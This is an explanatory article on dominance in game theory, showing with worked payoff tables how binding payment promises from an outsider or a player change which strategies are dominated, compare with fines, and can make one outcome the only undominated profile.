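# How payment promises change which strategies are dominated in a game

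## Strict dominance, weak dominance and undominated strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A player's strategy is dominated if one particular alternative never leaves the player worse off, whatever the others do, and leaves the player better off in at least one case. Which strategies are dominated depends on what the players would receive, so a binding promise to pay them according to what everyone does can change which ones are dominated. Either an outsider or one of the players can make such a promise. Sometimes the promise changes behaviour even though no one is paid.

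### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in strategic form specifies the players, the strategies available to each of them, and the payoff each receives for every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. The players choose simultaneously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), this condition concerns what the players know more than when they move, so one player may move long after another, provided the later one has not learned what the earlier one did. Here $s_i$ is a strategy of player $i$, $s_{-i}$ is the combination of everyone else's strategies, and $U_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ is player $i$'s payoff from the resulting profile.

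The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table below is the running example. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 7 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response to either choice. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much as any of their other strategies would, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no one can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, which gives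 each player 3, although both would prefer the 7 they would get from mutual cooperation.

### Strict and weak dominance

Strategy $a$ of player $i$ strictly dominates strategy $b$ of the same player if it pays more in every case:

$$U_i(a, s_{-i}) > U_i(b, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i}.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The margin is 2 if the other player cooperates and 3 if the other player defects.

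Weak dominance asks for less. Strategy $a$ weakly dominates $b$ if it never pays less and pays more at least once:

$$U_i(a, s_{-i}) \geq U_i(b, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i}, \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one } s_{-i}.$$

One change to the prisoner's dilemma is enough to show the difference. Let a lone cooperator receive 3 instead of 0:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
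| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 3 | 3, 3 |

Defection still yields 9 and cooperation 7 when the other player cooperates, but both yield 3 when the other player defects. Defection now dominates cooperation weakly but no longer strictly. (Every strictly dominated strategy is also weakly dominated.) Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but there are now two more. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gains nothing by switching and Column would fall from 9 to 7, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true with the roles reversed.

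A strictly dominated strategy can never appear in a Nash equilibrium, because switching to the strategy that dominates it would always give the player a higher payoff. A weakly dominated strategy can appear in one, and in some games the only equilibrium consists entirely of weakly dominated strategies. Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a game in which two players each name a real number of at least 1. The player who names the lower number receives that number minus 1, and the other gets nothing. If they tie, both get nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 1. But naming 1 always yields zero, while any higher number never yields less and sometimes yields more, so every other strategy weakly dominates naming 1.

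Whether one strategy dominates another depends on the players' payoffs, which the rules of a game do not settle. In an example from Bonanno's textbook, Sarah and Steven each choose Split or Steal. If both are selfish, Steal weakly dominates Split for each of them. If Sarah is fair-minded and benevolent, Split strictly dominates Steal for her, even though the rules and possible outcomes are the same. A promised payment from outside the game can also change which strategies are dominated, because it adds to what a player receives at some of the strategy profiles.

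A strategy is *undominated* if no other strategy of the same player weakly dominates it. It is *dominant* if it weakly dominates every other strategy of that player, and strictly dominant if it strictly dominates them all. In a game where two players each choose between the same two options and get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, both strategies are undominated and neither is dominant. Unlike these two terms, *best response* always refers to a particular choice by the other players. In the second table above, cooperating is a best response to defection even though defection weakly dominates it.

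Usage varies between authors. Much of the literature on payments writes "dominates" for what the definitions above call weak dominance. This is also common elsewhere. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025), for example, omits the adjective because it deals only with weak dominance. In *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (2009), "dominance" means weak dominance, while "weak dominance" means a looser relation that requires a payoff at least as high in every case, but not strictly higher in any. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, uses "dominates" for that looser relation. Two strategies with identical payoffs then dominate each other, whereas neither dominates the other under the definitions here. Bonanno's definition of a dominant strategy also allows such duplicates, unlike the one used here.

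### Mixtures and beliefs

A player can also choose at random by using a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the player's ordinary, or pure, strategies. Its payoff is the average of the pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. A mixed strategy can dominate a strategy that no pure strategy dominates. The following table shows only Row's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
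| **Top** | 4 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 1 |

Neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom, because Top does worse than Bottom against Right and Middle does worse than Bottom against Left. But tossing a fair coin to choose between Top and Middle earns 2 on average whatever Column does, and this mixed strategy strictly dominates Bottom.

If Bottom's payoff rises to 3 in both columns, no mixture of Top and Middle can match it in both, so Bottom is neither strictly nor weakly dominated. It is still not a best response to either of Column's pure strategies, because Top gives 4 against Left and Middle gives 4 against Right. A safe, middling strategy like this is easy to overlook when looking only for the best response to each of the opponent's pure strategies.

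Dominance between pure strategies depends only on how a player ranks the outcomes, so any payoffs in the same order give the same result. With mixtures, the sizes of the payoffs also matter because the player averages them. If each 4 in the table as printed is replaced with 1.5, Row's ranking of the outcomes is unchanged, but the coin toss is worth only 0.75, less than the 1 that Bottom gives. From here on, "undominated" means undominated by pure strategies unless mixtures are mentioned. This is the more cautious test, since it never rules out a strategy that would survive a test that includes mixtures.

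Dominance can be stated exactly in terms of beliefs, where a belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. The results go back to Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, and Apt states them for finite two-player games. Some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates $b$ if and only if $b$ is not optimal under any belief. Some pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates $b$ if and only if $b$ is not optimal under any belief that gives every choice by the other player a positive probability.

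Half of this is simple arithmetic. If $a$ has a higher payoff than $b$ in every case, it has a higher payoff on any weighted average of the cases. If $a$ does at least as well everywhere and better in one case, it has a higher payoff on any average that gives that case some weight. The other half needs a geometrical argument, which constructs a suitable belief for any undominated strategy. The table illustrates both halves. Let $p$ be the probability that Row gives to Left. Top's expected payoff is $4p$ and Middle's is $4(1-p)$. The larger of the two is never below 2, so Bottom is never optimal if its payoff is 1. If its payoff is 3, Bottom is optimal whenever $p$ is between one quarter and three quarters.

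With three or more players, beliefs have to allow for correlation. A player facing two opponents may think that both will go left or both will go right, without knowing which, and separate probabilities for each opponent can't express that. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler note in *Admissibility in Games* (2008) that the original work treated opponents' choices as independent. Under that assumption, some strategies may not be optimal under any allowed belief even though nothing strictly dominates them. When correlated beliefs are allowed, the strategies that are optimal under no belief are exactly the strictly dominated ones.

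### Removing dominated strategies

If players avoid dominated strategies, an analyst can eliminate those strategies. One round of elimination compares each strategy with the player's other strategies in the full game and deletes all players' dominated strategies at once, so the result is unambiguous. In a finite game, every player keeps at least one strategy. Moving repeatedly from a dominated strategy to one that dominates it never returns to an earlier strategy, so it must end at an undominated one. In an infinite game, a player may have no undominated strategy. In Apt's example, each player names a natural number and receives that number as a payoff, so every number is strictly dominated by the next.

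Iterated elimination carries on from there. Once some strategies have gone, others may become dominated in the smaller game, and the analyst deletes those too. The justification is that players who know that the others will not use the deleted strategies can ignore them. For strict dominance the procedure is well behaved, as this game from Apt illustrates:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
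| **Top** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Centre** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At the start, Top strictly dominates Bottom and Middle strictly dominates Right. Top does not yet strictly dominate Centre, because both give Row a payoff of 1 against Right. Deleting Right removes that tie, so Centre can be deleted next, followed by Bottom. With only Top left for Row, Column prefers Middle to Left. This leaves Top and Middle, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Deleting Bottom first, then Right, Centre and Left gives the same result.

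Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel proved in 1990 that the order of deleting strictly dominated strategies never affects the final result in a finite game. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) gives a short argument. Deletions can only remove combinations of opponents' strategies, so an inequality that held for every combination still holds for those that remain. If the dominating strategy is also deleted, some surviving strategy strictly dominates both.

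Weak dominance has no such protection, because its one strict inequality may sit in a case that someone else's deletion removes. Bonanno's textbook has a game, shown here with the rows relabelled, in which the order decides the outcome:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's strategy B strictly dominates both C and D. If the analyst deletes C first, Left and Right give Column the same payoff except against D, where Right is better, so Right weakly dominates Left. Once Left is deleted, B is Row's best strategy, and the process ends at B and Right, where each player gets 2. If the analyst deletes D first, Left and Right differ only against C, where Left is better, so Left weakly dominates Right. Once Right is deleted, A is Row's best strategy, and the process ends at A and Left, where Row gets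 4 and Column gets 0.

One remedy is to delete every dominated strategy at each step. In this game, C and D are then deleted together, which leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right, and the process stops with four profiles remaining. This rule allows only one possible result, but it is a convention, and Apt gives an example of a game that elimination reduces to a single profile only if one of the weakly dominated strategies is kept in the first round.

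Iterated weak dominance can also eliminate equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Apt adds a third option, Edge. If either player chooses it, both get −1. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to choose Edge, but Edge is weakly dominated, and deleting it leaves a game with no pure equilibrium.

### Do rational players avoid weakly dominated strategies?

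A player who wants a higher payoff has no reason to play a strictly dominated strategy. The case against playing weakly dominated strategies is less settled, although Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, calls the advice to avoid them one of the most basic tenets of game theory.

The usual argument against playing a weakly dominated strategy is caution. Switching to the strategy that dominates it never lowers the player's payoff and sometimes raises it, so anyone who thinks every case is possible, however unlikely, should switch. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) derives this advice in one line from beliefs that exclude none of the strategies under consideration. It adds that a strategy dominated against a short list of opponents' strategies may be undominated against a longer one, so whether it is dominated depends on what the player regards as possible.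 Brandenburger and colleagues also give a practical argument, that weak dominance yields sharp predictions in many applied games, and they name auctions and voting among the examples where weak and strict dominance can give different results.

The objection is that people are sometimes certain, or nearly certain, of what others will do. In the second version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator receives 3. If Row is sure that Column will defect, cooperating and defecting both pay 3, so cooperating is no mistake. If Column cooperates with probability $p$, defecting pays $2p$ more than cooperating. At $p = 0.01$ the advantage is 0.02, while mutual cooperation pays 7. In the original game the advantage is $2p + 3(1-p)$, which never falls below 2 whatever Row believes. Strict dominance thus guarantees a minimum incentive, while the incentive from weak dominance can shrink towards zero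 as players grow more confident about what others will do. Experiments are needed to determine whether real people respond to such a small advantage.

Samuelson, whose paper became a journal article in 1992, showed that the trouble goes deeper, because game theory itself can supply the certainty. If players are known to avoid dominated strategies, the others can rule out some of what they might do, and caution was supposed to forbid ruling anything out. One of his examples is this small game:

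| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom, because it is better if Column plays Right and equal otherwise. A cautious Row plays Top. Column knows this and plays only Left. But if Row knows that Column plays only Left, Top and Bottom are equally good, so dominance gives Row no reason to avoid Bottom. If Bottom is possible, Right becomes reasonable for Column, and then Row should go back to Top. Samuelson concluded that in this game it is inconsistent to assume common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on) that each player's possible choices are exactly the undominated ones.

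Samuelson considered letting players choose from only some of their undominated strategies, but rejected this because something other than dominance would then be excluding strategies. Brandenburger and colleagues instead changed the model of belief. A player holds a first hypothesis and further ones that are infinitely less likely but not ruled out. The later hypotheses only break ties. In Samuelson's game, Row's first hypothesis can be that Column plays Left and the second that Column plays Right. Top and Bottom do equally well under the first, so Row chooses Top because it does better under the second, which removes the circularity.

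The repair lets each player regard the other as infinitely more likely to be rational than irrational, and as reasoning in the same way, up to any finite number of levels. When the model contains a rich enough range of possible beliefs, each extra level corresponds to one more round of deleting weakly dominated strategies. But Brandenburger and colleagues also proved that in a broad class of such models, no player can reason through infinitely many levels, except in trivial games, because each level needs its own rank of likelihood and a player has only finitely many ranks.

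A single round of elimination requires only that each player treat every choice by the others as possible. Players need no opinion about whether the others are cautious too. In Samuelson's game, one round deletes Bottom but leaves Column both Left and Right, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The simpler objection still applies, because a Row player who is certain that Column will play Left has no reason to prefer Top to Bottom.

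## Dominance before and after a payment promise

In *K-Implementation* (2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outsider who has a stake in how others play a game. The outsider cannot change the rules, remove strategies or force the players to pay, but the players believe the outsider's promises to pay them.

### The modified game

A payment promise $V$ sets an amount $V_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for each player $i$ at each strategy profile. The amount can be zero but not negative, and it can depend on what the other players do as well as on what player $i$ does. Player $i$'s payoff becomes

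$$U_i(s_i, s_{-i}) + V_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

The game with these payoffs, written $U + V$, is the modified game. Its players and strategies are those of the original game.

Dominance is a comparison of payoffs, so a statement that a strategy is dominated is incomplete until it names them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is strictly dominated under $U$. Under $U + V$ it may be weakly dominated, undominated or dominant, depending on the promise. A player who never plays a dominated strategy looks at what they will actually receive, which is $U + V$, and so may reasonably choose a strategy that is dominated under $U$. (The distinction also matters when a delegate plays for payoffs that differ from the principal's.)

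Adding $V$ to $U$ makes sense only if both are in the same units. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that a common monetary unit measures all payoffs. If a unit of money is worth only half a unit of payoff to some player, every promise to that player must be twice as large to have the same effect. Adding money one for one also requires the tenth unit to be worth as much as the first. This requirement makes no difference to dominance between pure strategies when the original payoffs are themselves sums of money, because a larger sum is better than a smaller one however slowly its value grows, but it does make a difference once mixed strategies are allowed.

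### How large a promise must be

Suppose that strategy $y$ dominates strategy $s$ under $U$. The gap between them is the amount by which $y$ pays more:

$$g(s_{-i}) = U_i(y, s_{-i}) - U_i(s, s_{-i}).$$

The gap is never negative and is positive for at least one choice by the others. If the dominance is strict, it is positive for all of them. Now let someone promise player $i$ money for playing $s$ and nothing for playing $y$. The dominance ends if the promise is larger than the gap at a single profile:

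$$V_i(s, s_{-i}) > g(s_{-i}) \quad \text{for some } s_{-i}.$$

At that profile $s$ now gives a higher payoff than $y$, so $y$ no longer dominates $s$. The promiser can choose the profile where the gap is smallest, or one that the other players are unlikely to play. (Paying exactly the gap at every profile also works, because the two strategies then have identical payoffs and neither dominates the other.) If the promise also rewards $y$, the payment for $s$ must exceed the payment for $y$ by more than the gap.

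Where $s$ and $y$ tie, the gap is zero, so any positive payment is enough. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the police question two bank robbers separately. Each can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess to the robbery. If either confesses, both go to prison for four years. The table shows how many of those four years one robber avoids.

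| | Other stays silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Testify** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Confess** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testifying weakly dominates both alternatives, and all three strategies tie if the other prisoner confesses. If the police promised to take one day off the sentence of a prisoner who confesses when the other does too, confessing would become undominated because it would be the best choice in that case, even though it could still leave the prisoner four years worse off than testifying in another. If they instead promised the day to a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses, confessing would remain dominated, because it would tie with silence if the other testified and do worse than silence in the other two cases.

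### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

In the running example, a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 3 more if the other player defects. Let $v$ be the payment promised to Row for cooperating when Column cooperates, and $w$ the payment promised for cooperating when Column defects. Each entry in the middle two columns of the table gives Row's payoff if Column cooperates, followed by Row's payoff if Column defects.

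| Promise | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays | Dominance under $U + V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 0 | 9, 3 | Defection strictly dominates |
| $v = 2$ | 9, 0 | 9, 3 | Defection weakly dominates |
| $v = 3$ | 10, 0 | 9, 3 | Neither dominates |
| $w = 4$ | 7, 4 | 9, 3 | Neither dominates |
| $v = 3$, $w = 3$ | 10, 3 | 9, 3 | Cooperation weakly dominates |
| $v = 3$, $w = 4$ | 10, 4 | 9, 3 | Cooperation strictly dominates |

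If Row is promised exactly 2 for mutual cooperation, cooperating and defecting give Row the same payoff when Column cooperates, so defection dominates cooperation only weakly instead of strictly. If Column gets the same promise, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, although each player is using a weakly dominated strategy. Any promise above 2 makes cooperation undominated.

That is far from a prediction that Row will cooperate. Let $p$ be the probability that Row gives to Column's cooperating. With a promise of $v$ in that case only, cooperation is at least as good as defection when the expected gain covers the expected loss:

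$$(v - 2)\,p \;\geq\; 3(1 - p), \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \frac{3}{1 + v}.$$

If $v$ is 3, cooperating is a best response for Row only if Row thinks Column will cooperate with a probability of at least three quarters. A promise of 5 lowers this threshold to one half, and a promise of 29 lowers it to one tenth. No finite promise lowers it to zero, because defection is still better against a defector. If both players are promised 3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and players who expect each other to defect will go on defecting.

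The other single promise in the table also makes cooperation undominated, but it affects incentives quite differently. With $w = 4$ and no other payment, cooperating gives Row a higher payoff than defecting only if Column defects. Row should then cooperate if the probability that Column cooperates is at most one third. If both players have this promise, each pure equilibrium has one cooperator and one defector, so an outsider hoping for mutual cooperation would gain little from it. To judge a promise, one therefore needs to know which beliefs support playing a strategy after the promise, as well as whether the strategy is undominated.

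To make cooperation strictly dominant, the promiser has to offer more than 2 in one case and more than 3 in the other. If both players then cooperate, the promiser pays only the offer for mutual cooperation. The offer for cooperating against a defector is still necessary, because without it a player who feared that the other would defect would have a reason to defect too. Finding the least a promiser can spend to secure a particular outcome is a separate calculation.

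Adding money to a strategy never makes a player with fixed beliefs less willing to choose it. In *How to Make an Action Attractive*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2024) consider a person choosing between two actions whose monetary payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world, which can stand for the other players' choices. If a policymaker adds money to one action in some states and takes none away in others, everyone who preferred that action before still does, whatever their beliefs and however they value money, as long as they prefer more to less.

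Schemes that add money in one state and take it away in another carry no such guarantee. One example concerns smokers who might try to quit. Suppose success is worth 2, failure is worth −1 and not trying is worth 0. A smoker who cares only about the average payoff will try if the chance of success is at least one third. If the policymaker adds a reward of 1 for success and a fine of 1 for relapse, the payoffs become 3 and −2, and the required chance rises to two fifths. The scheme appeals to confident smokers, but a smoker who puts the chance at 35% would have tried without it and now will not.

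Pease and Whitmeyer also study people whose beliefs are not fixed, because they can pay to learn more before they choose. With three or more possible states, people may choose an action less often even though it has become better in a state-by-state comparison, because the change also affects what they find worth learning.

### Making a strategy dominant

Ending dominance takes one profile, but creating it takes all of them. For $s$ to dominate $y$ under $U + V$, the promise has to satisfy

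$$V_i(s, s_{-i}) - V_i(y, s_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(y, s_{-i}) - U_i(s, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } s_{-i},$$

with a strict inequality at least once. For $s$ to be dominant, this has to hold against every other strategy $y$ of the same player. The promiser can leave out any profile where $s$ is already a best response, provided that $s$ still does better than each alternative somewhere.

A game from Monderer and Tennenholtz needs very little. Two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and an agent gets half as much if they share. These are the first agent's payoffs:

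| | Other uses fast | Other uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Use fast** | 3 | 6 |
| **Use slow** | 4 | 2 |

Without a promise, neither of the first agent's strategies dominates the other. The outsider then promises the first agent 10 if both agents use the fast provider. Using the fast provider now gives the first agent 13 if the second agent also uses it and 6 otherwise, and it strictly dominates using the slow one. Any promise above 1 would have been enough for strict dominance. The outsider owes nothing if the second agent uses the slow provider.

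A promise to one player does not change which strategies are dominated for the other players. In this game, the second agent's payoffs are unchanged, so neither of that agent's strategies is dominated yet. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore also promise the second agent 10 if both agents use the slow provider, which makes the slow provider that agent's dominant choice. This second promise would be unnecessary under iterated elimination, because a second agent who knows that the first will use the fast provider gets 4 from the slow provider and only 3 from the fast one. The second promise covers the case where an agent avoids dominated strategies but does not know whether the other agent does.

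Promises can also make a dominated strategy dominant. Eidenbenz and colleagues describe two ways to do this in their prisoner example, treating time in prison as exchangeable for money. In one, the robbers' boss, Al Capone, wants both to stay silent. He promises each robber the value of one year for staying silent if the other does too, and of two years for staying silent if the other testifies. Silence then saves 4, 2 or 0 years, depending on what the other prisoner does, while testifying still saves 4, 1 or 0. Silence is now weakly dominant, and if both robbers stay silent, Capone owes them the value of two years in total.

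In the other version the police want confessions. They promise a prisoner who confesses a two-year reduction if the other testifies. If the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and also receives a reward worth one more year. Confessing then saves 5, 2 or 0 years, depending on whether the other stays silent, testifies or confesses. This is better than either alternative in the first two cases and equal in the third, so confessing is now weakly dominant, although both other strategies weakly dominated it under $U$. When both prisoners confess, each serves four years and the police owe nothing. A promise can therefore leave the players worse off, since without it both would have testified and served three years each. The police owe nothing because a prisoner whose partner confesses can't gain by doing anything else, whereas Capone has to pay because a prisoner whose partner stays silent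 would otherwise do better by testifying.

### Side effects on other strategies

A payment for a strategy cannot make that strategy dominated, but it can make other strategies dominated, even though their payoffs stay the same. In the next table, which shows only Row's payoffs, B strictly dominates C, and A and B are undominated.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 3 |
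| **C** | 0 | 2 |

B's payoff is 1 higher than C's in both columns. A promise of 1.5 for playing C against Right gives C payoffs of 0 and 3.5, and all three strategies are then undominated. If the promiser instead offers 2 for C in both columns, C's payoffs become 2 and 4, and C strictly dominates B. This eliminates B even if the promiser only wanted to make C available alongside it.

A promiser sometimes wants to leave only desired strategies undominated, and *Game Implementation* (2022) defines the promiser's problem as finding payments that do this. The promiser therefore has to check whether each of the player's strategies is dominated under the promise, including strategies that earn no payment.

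### Several dominating strategies

If several strategies dominate $s$, the promise must stop each of them from dominating $s$, but it can do so at different profiles. Only the undominated ones need checking, because dominance is transitive and, in a finite game, every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy. When only $s$ attracts a payment, dominance among the other strategies does not change, and no strategy that failed to dominate $s$ before can begin to do so.

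Row's payoffs in the following game are adapted from one of Apt's examples, with 3 in place of 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Before the promise, Top and Middle each weakly dominate Bottom. Bottom ties with Top against Right and with Middle against Left, so a small promise for Bottom in each column is enough to end both dominance relations. With a promise of 1 in each column, Bottom's payoff is 1 against both Left and Right. Bottom then does better than Top against Right and better than Middle against Left, so no pure strategy dominates it.

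A mixture of Top and Middle still strictly dominates Bottom. Tossing a fair coin between the two gives an average of 1.5 in either column, while Bottom now gives 1. A payment promise can therefore stop every pure strategy from dominating Bottom without stopping a mixture from doing so.

If a promise raises one payoff of a dominated strategy $s$ above every other payoff in its column, no pure or mixed strategy dominates $s$ any longer. For example, if Row gets 3.5 for playing Bottom against Left, no other strategy gives Row as much against Left, and no mixture of the others does either, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. Bottom is then Row's best choice whenever Row thinks the probability of Left is above about 0.46. The same method works in any game. The promiser picks one choice for each of the other players, finds the player's highest payoff against those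 choices, and promises enough to raise the payoff from $s$ above it.

Spreading the promise over both columns can reduce what the promiser might have to pay. Suppose that Row gets $v_L$ for playing Bottom against Left and $v_R$ for playing it against Right. A mixture that plays Top with probability $q$ pays $3q$ against Left and $3(1-q)$ against Right, and these two payoffs always add up to 3. Some mixture therefore dominates Bottom exactly when

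$$v_L + v_R < 3.$$

Promises of 1.5 in each column are just enough to prevent this. They add up to 3, but Row can collect at most 1.5 because Column makes only one choice. A promise in one column only would have to be at least 3. With the smaller promises, however, Bottom is a best choice only if Row thinks Left and Right are equally likely, and even then it ties with Top and Middle.

Promises of a penny in each column would have passed the pure-strategy test, which may make the test look too lenient. In the test's defence, according to *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021), Börgers showed in 1993 that dominance by pure strategies characterises a "robust" notion of rationality, and much of the work on designing mechanisms that depend little on players' beliefs also relies on this kind of dominance.

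The result of the pure-strategy test does not depend on the player's attitude to risk. Pease and Whitmeyer give an example with two states in which a safe action pays 0.4 in both, while each of two risky actions pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other. A risk-neutral player never chooses the safe action, because one of the risky actions always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. For a player whose utility is the square root of the money, the safe action gives a utility of about 0.63. Each risky action gives an expected utility of only 0.5 when the two states are equally likely, so the safe action is best.

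If all the payoffs are sums of money, whether Bottom is dominated also depends on the player's attitude to risk. After the promise of 1 in each column, Bottom is worth 1 to a player who values money at its square root. The coin toss between Top and Middle is worth half the square root of 3, about 0.87, so it no longer dominates Bottom. A promiser may know that a player prefers more money to less, but not how much the player dislikes risk. That promiser can be sure which pure strategies dominate one another in the modified game, but not which mixtures dominate other strategies.

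Monderer and Tennenholtz note that a dominant or dominated pure strategy remains so when all players may use mixed strategies.

### Rewards in place of fines

An outsider who can pay but cannot collect money may seem to be at a disadvantage compared with an authority that can impose fines. For dominance there is no difference. Suppose that player $i$ receives an additional amount $h_i(s_{-i})$ that depends only on what the others do. When the player compares two strategies $a$ and $b$, this amount appears on both sides and cancels:

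$$\big[U_i(a, s_{-i}) + h_i(s_{-i})\big] - \big[U_i(b, s_{-i}) + h_i(s_{-i})\big] = U_i(a, s_{-i}) - U_i(b, s_{-i}).$$

If a promised payment doesn't depend on the player's own strategy, the payoff differences between the player's strategies stay the same, and so do all dominance relations and best responses. Morris and Ui treat this in *Best Response Equivalence* (2003) as part of a wider equivalence that also allows multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive constant.

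To replace fines with rewards, the promiser finds the largest fine the player could incur for each combination of the others' choices, and adds that amount to the player's payoff from every strategy against that combination. The most heavily fined strategy then earns no reward, and the rest earn one. Here is Row's side of the prisoner's dilemma, first with a fine of 4 for defecting and then with a reward of 4 for cooperating.

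| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, with the fine in force** | 7 | 0 |
| **Defect, with the fine in force** | 5 | −1 |
| **Cooperate, with the reward in force** | 11 | 4 |
| **Defect, with the reward in force** | 9 | 3 |

Cooperation is strictly dominant under both the fine and the reward, by the same margins of 2 and 1. But if both players cooperate, the fine costs the authority nothing, while the reward costs the promiser 8 in total. The promiser could reduce that total by making each player's reward depend on what the other does, because a player whose opponent cooperates needs only a little over 2 to prefer cooperating. The total could not fall to zero, because without a payment when both cooperate, defecting would still give a higher payoff.

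Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest explain the difference in *Carrots, sticks and the multiplication effect* (2010). When people comply with a threat, whoever made it doesn't have to carry it out and can use the same punishment to back another threat, whereas someone who promises a reward has to pay it each time someone complies.

Models of populations in which people copy those who do better follow the same pattern. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), the chance that one person copies another depends on the payoff difference between cooperating and defecting. An institution can shift this difference in favour of cooperation by rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors. In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025), the cost of rewards rises with the number of cooperators, and the cost of punishment rises with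 the number of defectors. If the incentives are equally large and efficient, rewards cost less than punishment while cooperators are in the minority, but nine times as much when there are 90 cooperators and 10 defectors.

Fines cost less than rewards but are not necessarily better for the people in the game. In simulations with 50 individuals, *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) found that rewards and punishments of equal impact led to the same level of cooperation, but rewards gave positive social welfare over a much wider range of impacts and costs. Some defectors always remained to be punished because individuals occasionally changed strategy at random.

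Equivalence also fails for players who care about something other than which strategy is better against each choice by the others. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that adding an amount that depends only on the opponents' choices can change a player's maximin strategy, the one whose worst result is best. In the game with two service providers, the fast provider guarantees the first agent at least 3, and the slow one guarantees at least 2. Suppose this agent receives an extra 5 whenever the other agent uses the slow provider. The fast provider still guarantees 3, but the slow one now guarantees 4. An agent who uses the maximin strategy will switch from fast to slow, although the best response to each of the other agent's choices is unchanged.

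The additional amount cancels only if it goes to every strategy the player has, including leaving the game. Suppose Row can stay out of the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 whatever Column does. With the reward of 4 for cooperating, cooperation pays 11 or 4 and strictly dominates staying out. With the fine of 4 for defecting, cooperation pays 7 or 0. A Row player who expects Column to defect will then stay out, because 1 is better than 0 from cooperating or −1 from defecting. To have the same effect as the fine, a reward scheme would also have to pay Row 4 for staying out.

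*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) extends the standard economic model of law enforcement to include this option of leaving, as well as enforcement mistakes and people who differ in more than their cost of complying. In this model, rewards and sanctions of equal size can affect behaviour differently, and heavier expected sanctions do not always increase compliance.

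## Making one outcome the only undominated one

A promiser who wants one particular strategy profile has to make every other strategy of each player dominated. This can be expensive or free, depending on the profile. Monderer and Tennenholtz found an exact formula for the cost, in work they first presented at a conference in 2003.

### What the outsider can and cannot do

Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider cannot change the rules of the game. Their examples are a network manager who cannot change a communication protocol and a broker who cannot change how an agency auctions goods to the public. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that asks which rules produce good results, usually starts with someone who can write the rules, such as a government or a seller. The outsider's only power is that players can rely on its promises to pay. The model also assumes that the outsider can observe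 what everyone did. Eidenbenz and colleagues, using the same model, add the assumptions that the outsider knows the players' payoffs and that the players do not collude.

The model's only assumption about the players' reasoning is that they avoid dominated strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz preferred this to assuming a Nash equilibrium because equilibrium play requires each player to predict the others' play correctly, which is hard to justify when a game has several equilibria.

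A promise $V$ implements a profile $z$ if $z$ is the only profile of undominated strategies in the modified game $U + V$. Its cost is then the total payment due at $z$. The price of $z$, written $k(z)$, is the lowest cost for which any promise implements $z$. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound on those costs, since in some games there is no cheapest promise.)

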